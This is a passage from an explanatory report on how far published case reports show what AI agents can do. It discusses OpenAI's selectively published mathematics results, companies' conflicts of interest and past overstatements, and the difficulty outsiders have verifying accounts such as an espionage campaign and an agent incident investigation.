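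We can't estimate that frequency from these cases, because they are known for succeeding spectacularly or going badly wrong, and companies rarely write about ports they abandoned early. The mathematics release is a partial exception, since OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. If each group answered one problem, that would be about 9% of the problems, but this is not a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

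A case report also cannot show the minimum level of memory or planning needed. Sumner's agents succeeded with detailed guides, but they might also have succeeded with shorter ones or none. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the port several times with the same model, removing more of the records each time. Sumner estimates that one run costs $165,000, so this would be expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it.

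Most of what is known about the recent cases also comes from companies with an interest in how people see their models. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. OpenAI has overstated mathematical results before. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found existing solutions (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in a later set by GPT-6 Astra used earlier ideas without proper citation. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on those problems for at least a decade.

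Outsiders can check some of these accounts better than others. Anyone can read the mathematical manuscripts and run Bun, which is how people find errors in them. The account of the espionage campaign depends on Anthropic's private records, and some security researchers objected that the company had not published the technical details they needed to verify it.

The Hugging Face investigation falls between these. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI defined the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they used AI agents to analyse most of it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could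 take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

It is especially hard for outsiders to check whether a person or the AI system did the planning. A finished proof or program does not show how many times a person changed the instructions, and Anthropic itself produced the estimate of how little the attackers intervened in the espionage campaign.
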